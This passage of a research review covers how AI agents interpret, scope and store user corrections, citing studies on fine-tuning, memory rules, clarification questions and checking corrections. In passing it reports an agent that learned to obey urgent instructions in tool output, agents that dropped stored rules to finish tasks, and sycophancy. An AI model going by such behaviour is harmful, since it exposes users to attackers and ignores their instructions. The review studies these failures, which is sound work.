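In one example, the feedback is to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. Asking the model to write a queue in Python is in scope, asking whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near scope, and asking about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

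Fine-tuning then lowers a combined loss:

loss = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × L_SFT(near-scope)

L_SFT is the imitation loss from the section on revisions, except that the model imitates its own original answers. These two terms hold its behaviour in place wherever the feedback doesn't apply, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how firmly. L_DPO comes from a method called direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another:

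L_DPO = −log σ(log [P_new(revised) / P_old(revised)] − log [P_new(original) / P_old(original)])

P_old is the probability that the model gave an answer before training, and P_new is the probability it gives that answer now. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both P_new/P_old ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. This term doesn't involve any other prompt, so C3PO needs the other two terms.

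The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They wrote half of the feedback themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. For each test prompt, they compared the new answer with the original on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the new answer follows the feedback much better. Simple programs scored 14 pieces of feedback, such as those about length, and GPT-4 scored the others. The study then reports three numbers:

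- **S_in** is the average score on in-scope prompts, so higher is better.
- **S_out** is the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. It measures unwanted change, so lower is better.
- **S_overall** is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

| Method | S_in | S_out | S_overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
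| Imitating revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Imitating revised answers in scope and original answers elsewhere | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

A model that ignored the feedback would score about 0 on the first two measures and therefore 0.5 overall. Prompting scores only slightly higher, because it loses on irrelevant requests much of what it gains on relevant ones. DPO alone scores below 0.5. Compared with prompting, C3PO achieves about a sixth less adherence but causes about 70% less unwanted change.

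Every other attempt to limit the spread reduced adherence more in cases where the feedback did apply. When Mistral first reasoned about whether the feedback was relevant, unwanted change fell by half, but the model also stopped applying the feedback in many cases where it should have. Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter version of C3PO that required the model to match the original model's full set of word probabilities outside the feedback's scope, and adherence inside the scope dropped substantially.

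C3PO can be only as accurate as GPT-4's guess about scope. If GPT-4 treats emails to clients as near scope, training teaches the model to keep using emojis in them, even if the user wanted them removed there too. The experiment couldn't reveal this kind of mistake, because the test prompts were a fifth of each category, held back from training, and so share any error in the training prompts. The published examples of feedback also state where they apply, so they test whether a model can respect a stated boundary, which is easier than inferring one from a bare "no emojis".

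Users also make more than one correction. The researchers trained a separate set of weight changes for each of two pieces of feedback, then added the two sets together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as it had followed each alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen after fifty corrections.

### Storing corrections as rules

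More recent systems often leave the network alone and store corrections as text, which an agent reads at the start of later tasks. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe a system of this kind for coding agents. It works in six steps:

1. **Detect.** A language model reads each user message on its own and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. If unsure, it assumes that it might.
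2. **Interpret.** The model reads the recent conversation to find out what the user is referring to, what they reject and what they still accept. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user.
3. **Set the scope.** The system decides whether the requirement outlasts the current task and whether it covers one project or all of them. It also records any conditions and exceptions. If the scope stays unclear, it doesn't create a lasting rule.
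4. **Reconcile.** The system compares the correction with its existing rules, and can keep, revise, replace or add to them. It attaches an exception to the rule that the exception modifies, and removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.
5. **Prepare a check.** Where possible, the system writes a test of whether the agent has followed the rule and tries it on three to nine invented examples. A second model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels, and the system uses the check only if everything agrees.
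6. **Apply and check.** In later tasks, the system gives the agent the rules that apply, then checks its actions, files and replies. It can block an action or ask for a revision.

Step 3 often depends on a few words. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies until the refactor is done, whereas "in this project, do not add new dependencies" applies throughout the project. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers in place, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The emoji correction contains no such phrase, but it describes a situation that will recur, which suggests that the user wants the correction to last.

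*MindMemOS* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, similarly divides corrections into those for the current task, those for a particular kind of situation and those for the long term. It stores situation-specific corrections with the conditions under which they apply. It doesn't store corrections for the current task, but it can use them to delete a one-off instruction that it had wrongly stored as a memory.

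The check for compliance must also have the same scope as the correction. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." Suppose a comment says that a program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. An edit can reword the comment and still pass, but it fails if it keeps the retry and deletes the reason. The check doesn't apply to edits in other projects. If the system has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

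### Having the right rule and still breaking it

An agent that repeats a corrected mistake may have inferred the wrong rule, or it may have the right rule and fail to follow it. Zhou and colleagues isolated the second problem with 19 coding tasks taken from one user's work with coding agents over about two months. The tasks contained 29 checks for things the user had repeatedly asked for, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

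| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules in plain language | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with an explicit scope, and a check on the result | 70.1% |

The researchers wrote the plain-language rules by hand, so the agents in those rows didn't have to infer anything, but they still failed nearly half of the checks. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then didn't carry it out, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Giving them only the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list wasn't the main obstacle. The last row adds both a stated scope and a check, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. All the figures are based on a single user's habits.

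In a larger experiment, simulated users with written lists of preferences corrected agents during some tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without corrections. This table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, where the information keeps changing during a task, and on travel planning from MemoryArena. Each figure is the share of turns in which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. The last three rows use the same stored rules.

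| What the agent had | ClawArena | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| All learned rules as text | 58.7% | 16.9% |
| Relevant learned rules as text | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| Relevant learned rules, with checks and revisions | 39.2% | 12.6% |

For travel planning, reading the rules was almost enough. On ClawArena, checking prevented many more violations, although the text-only results varied widely between the three simulated users. The 39.2% that remains could come from rules that TellOnce got wrong or missed, or from rules that the agent ignored. A developer could test this by replacing the learned rules with the user's true preferences and running the tasks again. Any violations that disappeared would have come from wrong or missed rules.

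A violation rate is also a poor measure of overgeneralization. An agent that applied every rule everywhere could still have a low violation rate, unless a rule broke another preference. The task scores are somewhat reassuring, since TellOnce stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competing method on each benchmark, but a user may dislike a change that doesn't affect the task score.

### When a memory is worse than none

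*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) directly tests whether stored corrections spread too far. Its benchmark, DC-Bench, contains 71 scenarios for a financial analyst agent and a customer support agent. In a typical scenario, a user corrects the agent's work on one company, and the agent is then tested on another. The agent should carry over some corrections, such as a preferred format, but not others.

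One study compared several memory systems. The simplest cuts old conversations into pieces and retrieves those that resemble the current request. The most elaborate, forge_dc, has a language model turn each correction into a short command, keeping qualifiers such as "for enterprise clients". It also links each command to the point in a task where following it would have prevented the mistake, and shows the agent that command when a similar point comes up.

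| Scenarios | No memory | Mem0 | Pieces of old conversations | forge_dc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope precision (8) | 50% | 45% | 65% | 96% |
| Exceptions (3) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| All 71 | 10% | 12% | 55% | 95% |

The agent without a memory does fairly well on scope and exceptions because the right response is sometimes to change nothing, but its overall score shows that changing nothing achieves little elsewhere. A benchmark with only cases where corrections shouldn't apply would favour an agent that never learns, and one with only cases where they should apply would favour an agent that overgeneralizes.

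In one scenario, the agent had to avoid applying a correction to a case where it would do harm. It scored 100% with no memory, 40% with pieces of old conversations, and 0% with each of three more advanced systems that the researchers built. It also scored 100% with forge_dc and with Mem0, though Mem0 barely improved on having no memory across the whole benchmark. The agent in these tests was Claude Opus 4.7, so overgeneralization isn't confined to small models like the one Stephan and colleagues used. Vahdat and Vaezipoor recommend that a memory system learn only from failures and corrections, and offer no guidance when nothing needs to change.

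A correction can be limited to certain people as well as to certain situations. If two colleagues share an agent and have asked for different revenue measures, forge_dc uses the preference of whoever is asking. If that person hasn't expressed one, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies neither rule.

When the researchers attached a one-sentence reason to each rule, scores stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tried, although a reason might be expected to help with scope. For example, an agent told that the boss finds emojis unprofessional could work out whether to use them with a client. The researchers suggest that a model given a reason sometimes evaluates it and overrides the rule.

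The same people designed the benchmark, the scoring and the winning system, so forge_dc's 95% may overstate how well it works. The categories on scope and exceptions are also very small. The simpler systems' failures are harder to dismiss, because one clear case is enough to show that a stored correction can do harm.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

TellOnce tests whether its check matches the rule, but not whether the rule improves the agent's work. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the rule itself before an agent stores it. The paper studies lessons that agents write for themselves after finishing a task, not corrections from users, but the problem of scope is the same because the agent has to generalize from one episode.

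They first let an agent write lessons freely, and compared its performance with and without each lesson on four groups of cases:

- **Source replay:** the original task and minor variations of it.
- **Near transfer:** tasks that differ on the surface but call for the same behaviour.
- **Boundary contrast:** tasks that look similar but don't call for it.
- **Archived success:** tasks that the agent could already do.

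Many lessons helped on closely related tasks but did harm in boundary cases. Broad lessons without clear conditions did considerably more damage than specific ones, both in boundary cases and on tasks the agent had previously solved. Storing every lesson that improved performance on the task it came from let errors accumulate.

The researchers then built a system that writes each lesson as a condition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a way to check it. The condition does the same job as the gate in OopsieRecover's cost functions. Before storing a lesson, the system tries it out temporarily on 8 cases where it should help, 16 chosen to expose overgeneralization and 16 that the agent already handles. It stores the lesson only if all three of these hold:

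- The average score on the first group rises by at least 3 percentage points.
- The lesson fails in at most 5% of the second group.
- The average damage in the third group is at most 1 point.

In one run, the system considered 380 lessons and stored 104. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first group to qualify. On average, those 101 failed in 22.8% of the cases designed to expose overgeneralization and lowered scores on previously solved tasks by 4.9 points. Excluding the lessons it sent back for narrowing, about half of those that qualified on the first group failed the other tests.

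Narrowing a lesson can make it usable if its failures have something in common. One agent learned to edit the existing calendar event, not create a new one, whenever a request mentions "reschedule". This raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help, but it failed 3 of the 16 boundary tests, which included requests to add a second event or change only a reminder. The system then restricted the lesson to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. This lowered the gain to 7.6 points, but it eliminated the boundary failures and reduced the loss on previously solved tasks from 2.7 points to 0.8.

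Other lessons have no safe narrower version. In a security test, an agent learned to follow urgent instructions that appeared in the output of its tools, which sped up some tasks but exposed the agent to attackers. The lesson failed in 5 of 16 tests, and the system rejected it because no narrower condition cleanly separated the good cases from the bad.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

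| Version | Gain where lessons should help | Failure rate in cases designed to expose overgeneralization | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Without those cases | 11.7% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| Without narrowing | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| With a language model's judgement replacing programmed checks | 10.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

Removing the difficult cases nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons. Removing the narrowing step had a smaller effect on harm and a larger effect on the gain, which makes sense because the system would reject a lesson it couldn't narrow. Narrowing therefore mainly saves useful lessons that the agent would otherwise lose.

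With a limit of 5%, a single failure in 16 tests is enough to block a lesson, but a lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases would still have about a 19% chance of passing all 16 (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). The method also needs a program that can check the result of each case, which is rarely possible for complaints about tone, and the table suggests that a language model is a poor substitute. A user who corrects an agent in passing won't supply 40 test cases, and if a language model writes them, the system depends on that model's guess about scope, as C3PO does.

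### A popular lesson that was wrong

Designers might hope to avoid this testing by trusting lessons that recur. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system at IBM that merges similar lessons and counts how many went into each guideline. One guideline with a high count told the agent to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned" when a service returns a list one page at a time.

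The advice works only if the agent knows the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the service returned five items per page by default. Because the first page had fewer than 20 items, the agent concluded that it had reached the end and missed the rest. The agent then failed a task that it had completed without any memory. The researchers say that the count measures recurrence, not correctness.

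They repaired the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the page limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. The new guideline removes the assumption that had made the old one fail but, unlike the calendar rule, doesn't apply in fewer situations. Success on the hardest tasks then rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, or about four tasks. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, so the evidence for the repair is that the failure traced to the old guideline went away, not that the score rose. A test on previously solved tasks, like the one Tang and colleagues use, might have caught the fault before the agent stored the guideline.

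Rare lessons were valuable. The researchers first asked a language model to compress everything into a few highly relevant rules. The 12 rules it produced raised the success rate of one strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, by 2.9 points. A fuller set of 191 guidelines, 144 of which each came from a single lesson, raised it by 9.5 points. A summary tends to drop such lessons because each describes a situation that came up only once.

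### Broad and narrow defaults

When a correction doesn't settle its own scope, the agent needs a default. A broad one saves the user from repeating the correction, and a narrow one limits collateral change. The choice matters only in the disputed situations, which the broad reading covers and the narrow one doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the correction to apply in such a situation, *c* the cost of applying it where they don't, and *r* the cost of leaving it out where they do. The broad reading has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c* and the narrow one *p* × *r*, so the broad reading is better when:

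*p* > *c* / (*c* + *r*)

If applying a correction too broadly is as bad as applying it too narrowly, the agent should choose the broad reading when the correction probably applies in more than half of the disputed situations. If applying it too broadly is three times as bad, the threshold rises to three quarters. "Don't delete files without asking me" calls for a broad reading, because unnecessary questions are a nuisance and lost files can be a disaster. For the emoji correction, the harms are closer, and they depend on how much the user minds sending a client an emoji or a friend a stiff birthday message.

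The quality of the method matters as much as the default. In Stephan and colleagues' results, prompting gained 0.677 on each relevant request and caused 0.503 of unwanted change on each irrelevant one. If both are weighted equally, prompting does more good than harm only when the correction is relevant to more than 43% of requests. For C3PO, the threshold is 21%. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, since the test contained many near-scope prompts, which are harder than ordinary unrelated requests. Still, a correction about writing to one's boss would probably be relevant to less than a fifth of most people's requests.

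The two mistakes also differ in how easily users notice them. If an emoji appears in the next email to the boss, the user can see it and object again. But they may never notice that emojis have disappeared from other messages, or may not connect the change with a remark they made a month ago. This is a reason to apply a correction narrowly at first, as TellOnce does by not storing a rule whose scope is uncertain. An agent can also ask how far a correction should reach, though this interrupts the user.

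Narrow rules accumulate, however, and some models do worse with a long list than with a selection from it. A weaker model in the IBM study, gpt-oss-120b, completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. A system that stores many narrow rules therefore needs a good way to select the relevant ones, and it can get a rule's scope wrong when selecting it as well as when writing it.

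As a compromise, an agent can start with the narrow reading and widen it when the user makes the same correction in a different situation. If the user also deletes the emojis from an email to a client, a single rule covering all work emails would explain both corrections. But the user may instead object to emojis in anything formal, including a letter to a landlord. An agent that widened the rule to everything would go beyond its evidence, since neither correction involved a message to a friend.

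## When to ask, check or decline

An agent that receives a correction can act on its best guess about what the user meant, ask them, try a reversible change and see how they react, or dispute the correction. A question takes up the user's time, but a wrong guess leaves the fault in place and may change something that was fine.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking pays when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest target, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking. If the answer will settle the matter, the agent should ask when:

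(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

In the coffee example, the words and timing of "Careful, it's full" gave tilt a probability of 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for the other targets. Suppose a wrong guess has a loss of 10 and a question has a loss of 1. Acting on tilt then has an expected loss of 0.24 × 10 = 2.4, which is more than 1, so the robot should ask. If tilt had a probability of 0.95, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot should act.

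The break-even probability is 0.9 with these penalties, but it falls to 0.5 if the penalty for a wrong guess is only 2 units. A fixed confidence threshold can't adjust to this. With the block-stacking agent's threshold of 0.7, the robot would act on tilt at a probability of 0.76, however expensive the laptop was.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this rule into language-model agents. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, proposes questions with a fixed set of answers, and predicts how each answer would change the probabilities. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting a penalty for asking it. If no question has a positive net gain, the agent acts.

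The rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping. In one test that mixed low-stakes guesses about animals with high-stakes diagnoses, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. However, the researchers specified the penalty for asking a question and the reward for a right answer, whereas a robot that hears "No, careful" would have to estimate both.

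### Questions that separate the candidates

A question is useful only if different answers would lead the agent to act differently. The table applies this to the coffee robot, with probabilities of 0.76 for tilt, 0.19 for speed and 0.05 for the route.

| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Reduction in loss | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was I tilting it too much?" | 0.5 | 1.9 | Yes |
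| "Was I going too fast?" | 0.5 | 1.9 | Yes |
| "Was I too close to the laptop?" | 1.9 | 0.5 | No |
| "Should I be more careful?" | 2.4 | 0 | No |

If the owner answers "no" to the first question, the robot will guess speed, and it will be wrong only if the complaint was about the route. The question about speed is just as good because it also separates the two leading candidates. The question about the laptop will usually get a "no", and the robot still won't know whether the complaint was about tilt or speed. The owner will certainly say "yes" to the last question, so the robot learns nothing.

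An open question such as "What should I change?" takes more effort to answer, but it could reveal that the owner was worried about a guest's sleeve. The calculation leaves out this benefit because the sleeve isn't on the robot's list.

Sometimes the robot doesn't know a word that the user relies on. Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2024), in *SECURE*, told a robot arm to put the two granny smith apples in a basket when it couldn't tell granny smiths from other apples. Before acting, the robot can ask the user to point to examples. It scores each option, including attempting the task, as follows:

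score = θ₁ × expected information gain + θ₂ × expected reward

Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about which objects each word describes. The robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and −1 for failing. Each question also has a negative reward, which becomes more negative the more objects the user must point to and the more descriptive words the question contains. The robot learns the weights θ₁ and θ₂ from experience.

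SECURE also draws logical conclusions from the answers. If there are five apples on the table and two are granny smiths, ten different pairs could be the granny smiths. If the user points to "a granny smith", four pairs remain possible, and if they point to "the two granny smiths", only one does. Like the block-stacking agent, the robot learns from the fact that a remark is a correction. If it picks up an apple and hears "No. This is a golden delicious", it infers that the apple isn't a granny smith.

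In 24 runs with real apples, each covering four scenes, SECURE earned an average total reward of 0.47. A robot that asked questions but took the answers literally averaged −3.45, hardly better than the −3.70 of a robot that asked nothing and learned only from corrections. The literal robot often asked to see "a granny smith" and then picked up several wrong apples.

At the start of each task, SECURE recognised granny smiths about as accurately as the robot that learned only from corrections (52% versus 51%). Its advantage therefore probably came from asking a good question before acting, not from learning the concept better.

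The robot can also ask a question after a correction. *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) gives a sample conversation in which the robot first asks whether a particular apple is a granny smith. The teacher says no, which rules out only that apple, and the robot then picks up a golden delicious. After the teacher corrects it, the robot puts the apple back and asks to see both granny smiths.

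### Trying a change and watching the reaction

A wrong guess does less harm if the agent can undo it. If the owner is watching and can object again, the coffee robot's loss from a wrong guess might be 2 units instead of 10. Levelling the cup without asking would then have an expected loss of 0.24 × 2 = 0.48, which is less than the loss from asking a question. This doesn't hold when the cup is over the laptop, because the robot can't undo a spill.

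Software agents can probably use this option more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each action in isolation, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people often keep earlier versions of their work.

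A trial also has to distinguish between the behaviours the correction might refer to. If the robot slows down and levels the cup on the same trip, the owner's satisfaction won't show which change mattered. Changing only the tilt is more informative, but if the owner says nothing, they may have looked away.

People often act and then invite a correction. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines conversations in which one person, the architect, tells another, the builder, what to build. Some of the builders' apparent clarification questions were a polite way to say that they had finished and were ready for a correction. A robot could likewise level the cup and ask, "Is that better?"

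### How often language models ask, and what it costs

Language models often don't ask about ambiguities they can recognise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

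The newest of these models was GPT-4.1, and more recent agents do stop to ask. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 13% of its stops, it was clarifying a vague or incomplete request. In 32% of interruptions, users were giving missing technical context or a correction. The figures don't show what Claude Code did when one of those corrections was ambiguous, and Su and Cardie didn't test corrections either.

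A model can also ask too much. In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect ambiguous instructions and ask about them, which raised a real robot's success rate from 69.6% to 97.1%. In a separate test on simulated scenes, the model caught 97% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 52% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. The researchers had built the dataset so that about half of the instructions were ambiguous. If the same was true of the test set, the model flagged about 93% of the instructions, so asking about every one would have done almost as well.

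Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured how much effort such questions take from users. Each question adds 1 unit of effort, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. To validate the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When people thought one conversation took more effort, the measure also gave it a higher score 75% of the time.

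In one study, eight models handled customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the task score. The agents would have earned some of that score without asking anything, so the limits removed a larger share of the gain from asking than the 6% to 14% drop in the total score.

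How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of cost as any other model. Checking each planned question against the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by another 13%, with little effect on the score. The coffee robot could use the same check. It shouldn't ask whether the cup was tilting, because its sensors recorded that, but only the owner can say whether the tilt was the problem.

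### When the teacher corrects the wrong move

The calculations so far assume that the person was right to object. Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, dropped this assumption for their block-stacking agent. Their simulated teacher sometimes misses a mistake or objects after a correct move, as a person might when they notice an earlier mistake.

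The agent observes that a correction came straight after its move, but it has to infer whether the correction fits that move. Suppose the teacher misses 10% of mistakes and wrongly objects to 5% of correct moves, and the agent gives its last move a 30% chance of having broken a rule. If it hears a correction, that chance rises to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

If the teacher says nothing, the probability that the move broke a rule falls to 4%. If the agent had given the move only a 2% chance of breaking a rule, a correction would raise that to 27%, and the agent should conclude that the teacher probably meant something else.

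In the experiments, an agent that trusted every correction did much worse when the teacher made such errors about direct violations. In some cases it never learned the task and ended up acting almost at random. An agent that allowed for the teacher's errors also made more mistakes than with a perfect teacher, but it rarely failed so badly.

When the teacher's only mistake was missing indirect violations, the two agents did equally well, because every correction they heard was still valid. The researchers told the second agent exactly how often the teacher erred, but a household robot would have to estimate this from experience.

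### Checking a correction against the world

A person can also be wrong about the facts. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a text-based simulation of household tasks. A simulated user tells the agent where an object is, and the agent treats the claim as a hypothesis until its observations support or contradict it. The agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the place or ask the user.

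If π is the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses are:

- **Accept:** (1 − π) × the cost of accepting a false claim
- **Reject:** π × the cost of rejecting a true claim

In one example, the user says that a saltshaker is in a cabinet. With π at 0.5 and a loss of 1 for either mistake, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and inspecting has a loss of 0.10, so the agent inspects the cabinet. The cabinet is closed, which is no evidence either way, so the agent opens it. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

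The researchers created 162 starting situations. For each, they wrote a true claim and a false one, each in three wordings, which gave 972 corrections. Always accepting the correction was right half the time, and so was always rejecting it. Agents that inspected the place were right every time, but the design guarantees this, since an inspection reveals everything there.

Deciding when to skip the inspection is harder. Cheng and colleagues gave their agent counts of where objects had been in training tasks, which it used to estimate π. They then compared it with other agents in 308 scenarios. They penalised each agent for its actions and questions, and added 6 to the total for each wrong decision.

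| Compared with an agent that | Difference in average total cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects whenever it can | −0.577 | −0.765 to −0.321 |
| Can inspect or ask, but always starts with π = 0.5 | −0.517 | −0.714 to −0.252 |
| Uses the counts, but can't inspect or ask | −0.639 | −1.275 to −0.166 |
| Uses the counts and can ask, but can't inspect | −0.208 | −0.630 to 0.224 |

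The full agent had the lowest average cost, but the last interval includes zero, so we can't tell whether inspecting helps an agent that can already ask. The full agent made 4 wrong decisions, compared with 32 for the agent that relied on the counts alone, but every agent still completed every task. The study had no human participants, and inspecting a room with a real camera would be less reliable.

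Cheng and colleagues also allow for unhelpful answers. At their medium setting, a reply has a 70% chance of settling the question, and a reply that settles it has a 90% chance of being right. If the coffee robot's owner answered like this, asking would have an expected cost of:

1 + 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.42

The three terms are the loss from asking the question, the loss if the robot still has to guess, and the loss if it follows a wrong answer. Their total is slightly more than the loss of 2.4 from acting straight away, so the question is no longer worth asking.

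### Facts, preferences and the last word

An agent can look for a saltshaker, but nothing it observes can show that an owner is wrong to want the cup carried more slowly. Many corrections are at least partly about preferences. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations with chatbots. The model classified 47.9% as containing something useful for everyone who asks the same question. The rest included personal requirements, such as a user's request that a pasta recipe be vegan, made only after asking for the recipe.

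Some corrections contain both a factual claim and a preference. If the owner says "You spilled it, so go slower", the robot can check whether the desk is wet. If the desk is dry, the robot can say so, but the owner may still want it to go slower.

An agent that accepts every correction will learn its users' mistakes. Researchers call uncritical agreement with a user's false belief *sycophancy*. But an agent that often disputes corrections makes users argue for changes they are entitled to make, which weakens their authority over it.

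A model's own opinion is a poor basis for deciding when to dispute a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which fixed the fault. It chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could also repair the fault without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. A model that rejects whatever looks wrong to it is therefore more likely to reject a valid correction when it needs one. It has better grounds for disputing a correction if it first checks, for example by looking in the cabinet or rerunning a calculation.

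The agent should also weigh the harm each mistake would do. It should accept a claim if π is above the harm of accepting a false claim divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of rejecting a true one. This is the same kind of threshold as for choosing between a broad and a narrow scope. If someone shouts "Stop, it's spilling!" at a robot, stopping for no reason might do 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real spill 20, so the robot should stop if there is more than about a 5% chance that the person is right. If a user says "Delete that folder, it's only old backups", the harms might be reversed, and the agent should then be more than about 95% sure that the user is right before it deletes anything. It can usually look inside the folder first.

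Cheng and colleagues' formulas give no weight to the user's authority. If the penalty is 6 for either mistake and 1 for checking, the agent will reject any claim with a probability below 1/6 without checking it. So if an owner keeps the salt in the fridge, the robot could overrule them because other people keep theirs in a cupboard. Designers could prevent this by letting the agent reject only claims that its own observations contradict, but it would then have to check more often.

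An agent can also follow a correction once without storing it as a lasting rule. If a user insists that a failing software test is out of date, a coding agent can skip the test this time and say why it thinks the test is still valid. It can wait for more evidence before it stores a rule, as TellOnce creates no lasting rule when a correction's scope is unclear. If the user was right, they may have to repeat the correction.

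## Measuring misattribution

Suppose two agents, A and B, each receive 100 corrections and fix 80 of the faults. While doing so, A breaks 5 things that were right and B breaks 40. Both score 80% if we count only the faults they fixed, but if we subtract what they broke, A has a net gain of 75 and B of 40.

Some measures from earlier sections do include this damage. Stephan and colleagues report S_out next to S_in, and Kwon and colleagues subtract broken successes from recovered failures. The counts of repeated mistakes in the block-stacking experiments measure how quickly an agent learns. But we can't tell from any of these numbers what an agent thought a correction was about. B may have misread many corrections, or it may have understood them all and made clumsy changes. An agent can also fix the right fault without identifying it. For example, an agent that responds to every complaint about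 an email by changing its tone and halving its length will satisfy most users who disliked either the tone or the length.

A good result can also hide a remaining fault. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, in which experts marked the first wrong step. In the easiest of its four problem sets, 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% in the hardest.

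### A test with known targets

To measure attribution directly, a developer has to know what the speaker meant. One way is to decide it in advance:

1. Write a behaviour with two faults. For example, an email to a customer is both gushing and twice as long as it needs to be.
2. Choose a correction that fits both faults equally well, such as "This is a bit much."
3. Use each email twice, once with tone as the intended target and once with length.
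4. Add a single cue that points to the intended target.
5. Ask the agent what the user meant. Separately, give it a new task and see which fault has gone.

The cues could look like this:

| Cue | Tone is the target | Length is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The user interrupts during a gushing sentence near the start | The user interrupts during a plain paragraph near the end |
| Pointing | The user highlights "absolutely thrilled" | The user highlights a plain paragraph that repeats an earlier one |
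| Earlier dialogue | "This customer hates flattery." | "This customer only skims her email." |
| None | No cue | No cue |

The last row checks the test itself. Without a cue, the agent sees the same thing whether the user means tone or length, so any answer it gives is right for one version and wrong for the other, and its accuracy should be about 50%. If it scores well above that, the two versions must differ in some way the developer overlooked. If accuracy is 50% without a cue, rises to 80% with highlighting and stays at 50% with timing, the agent uses the highlighting and ignores the timing. A developer who adds all three cues at once can't tell which the agent used.

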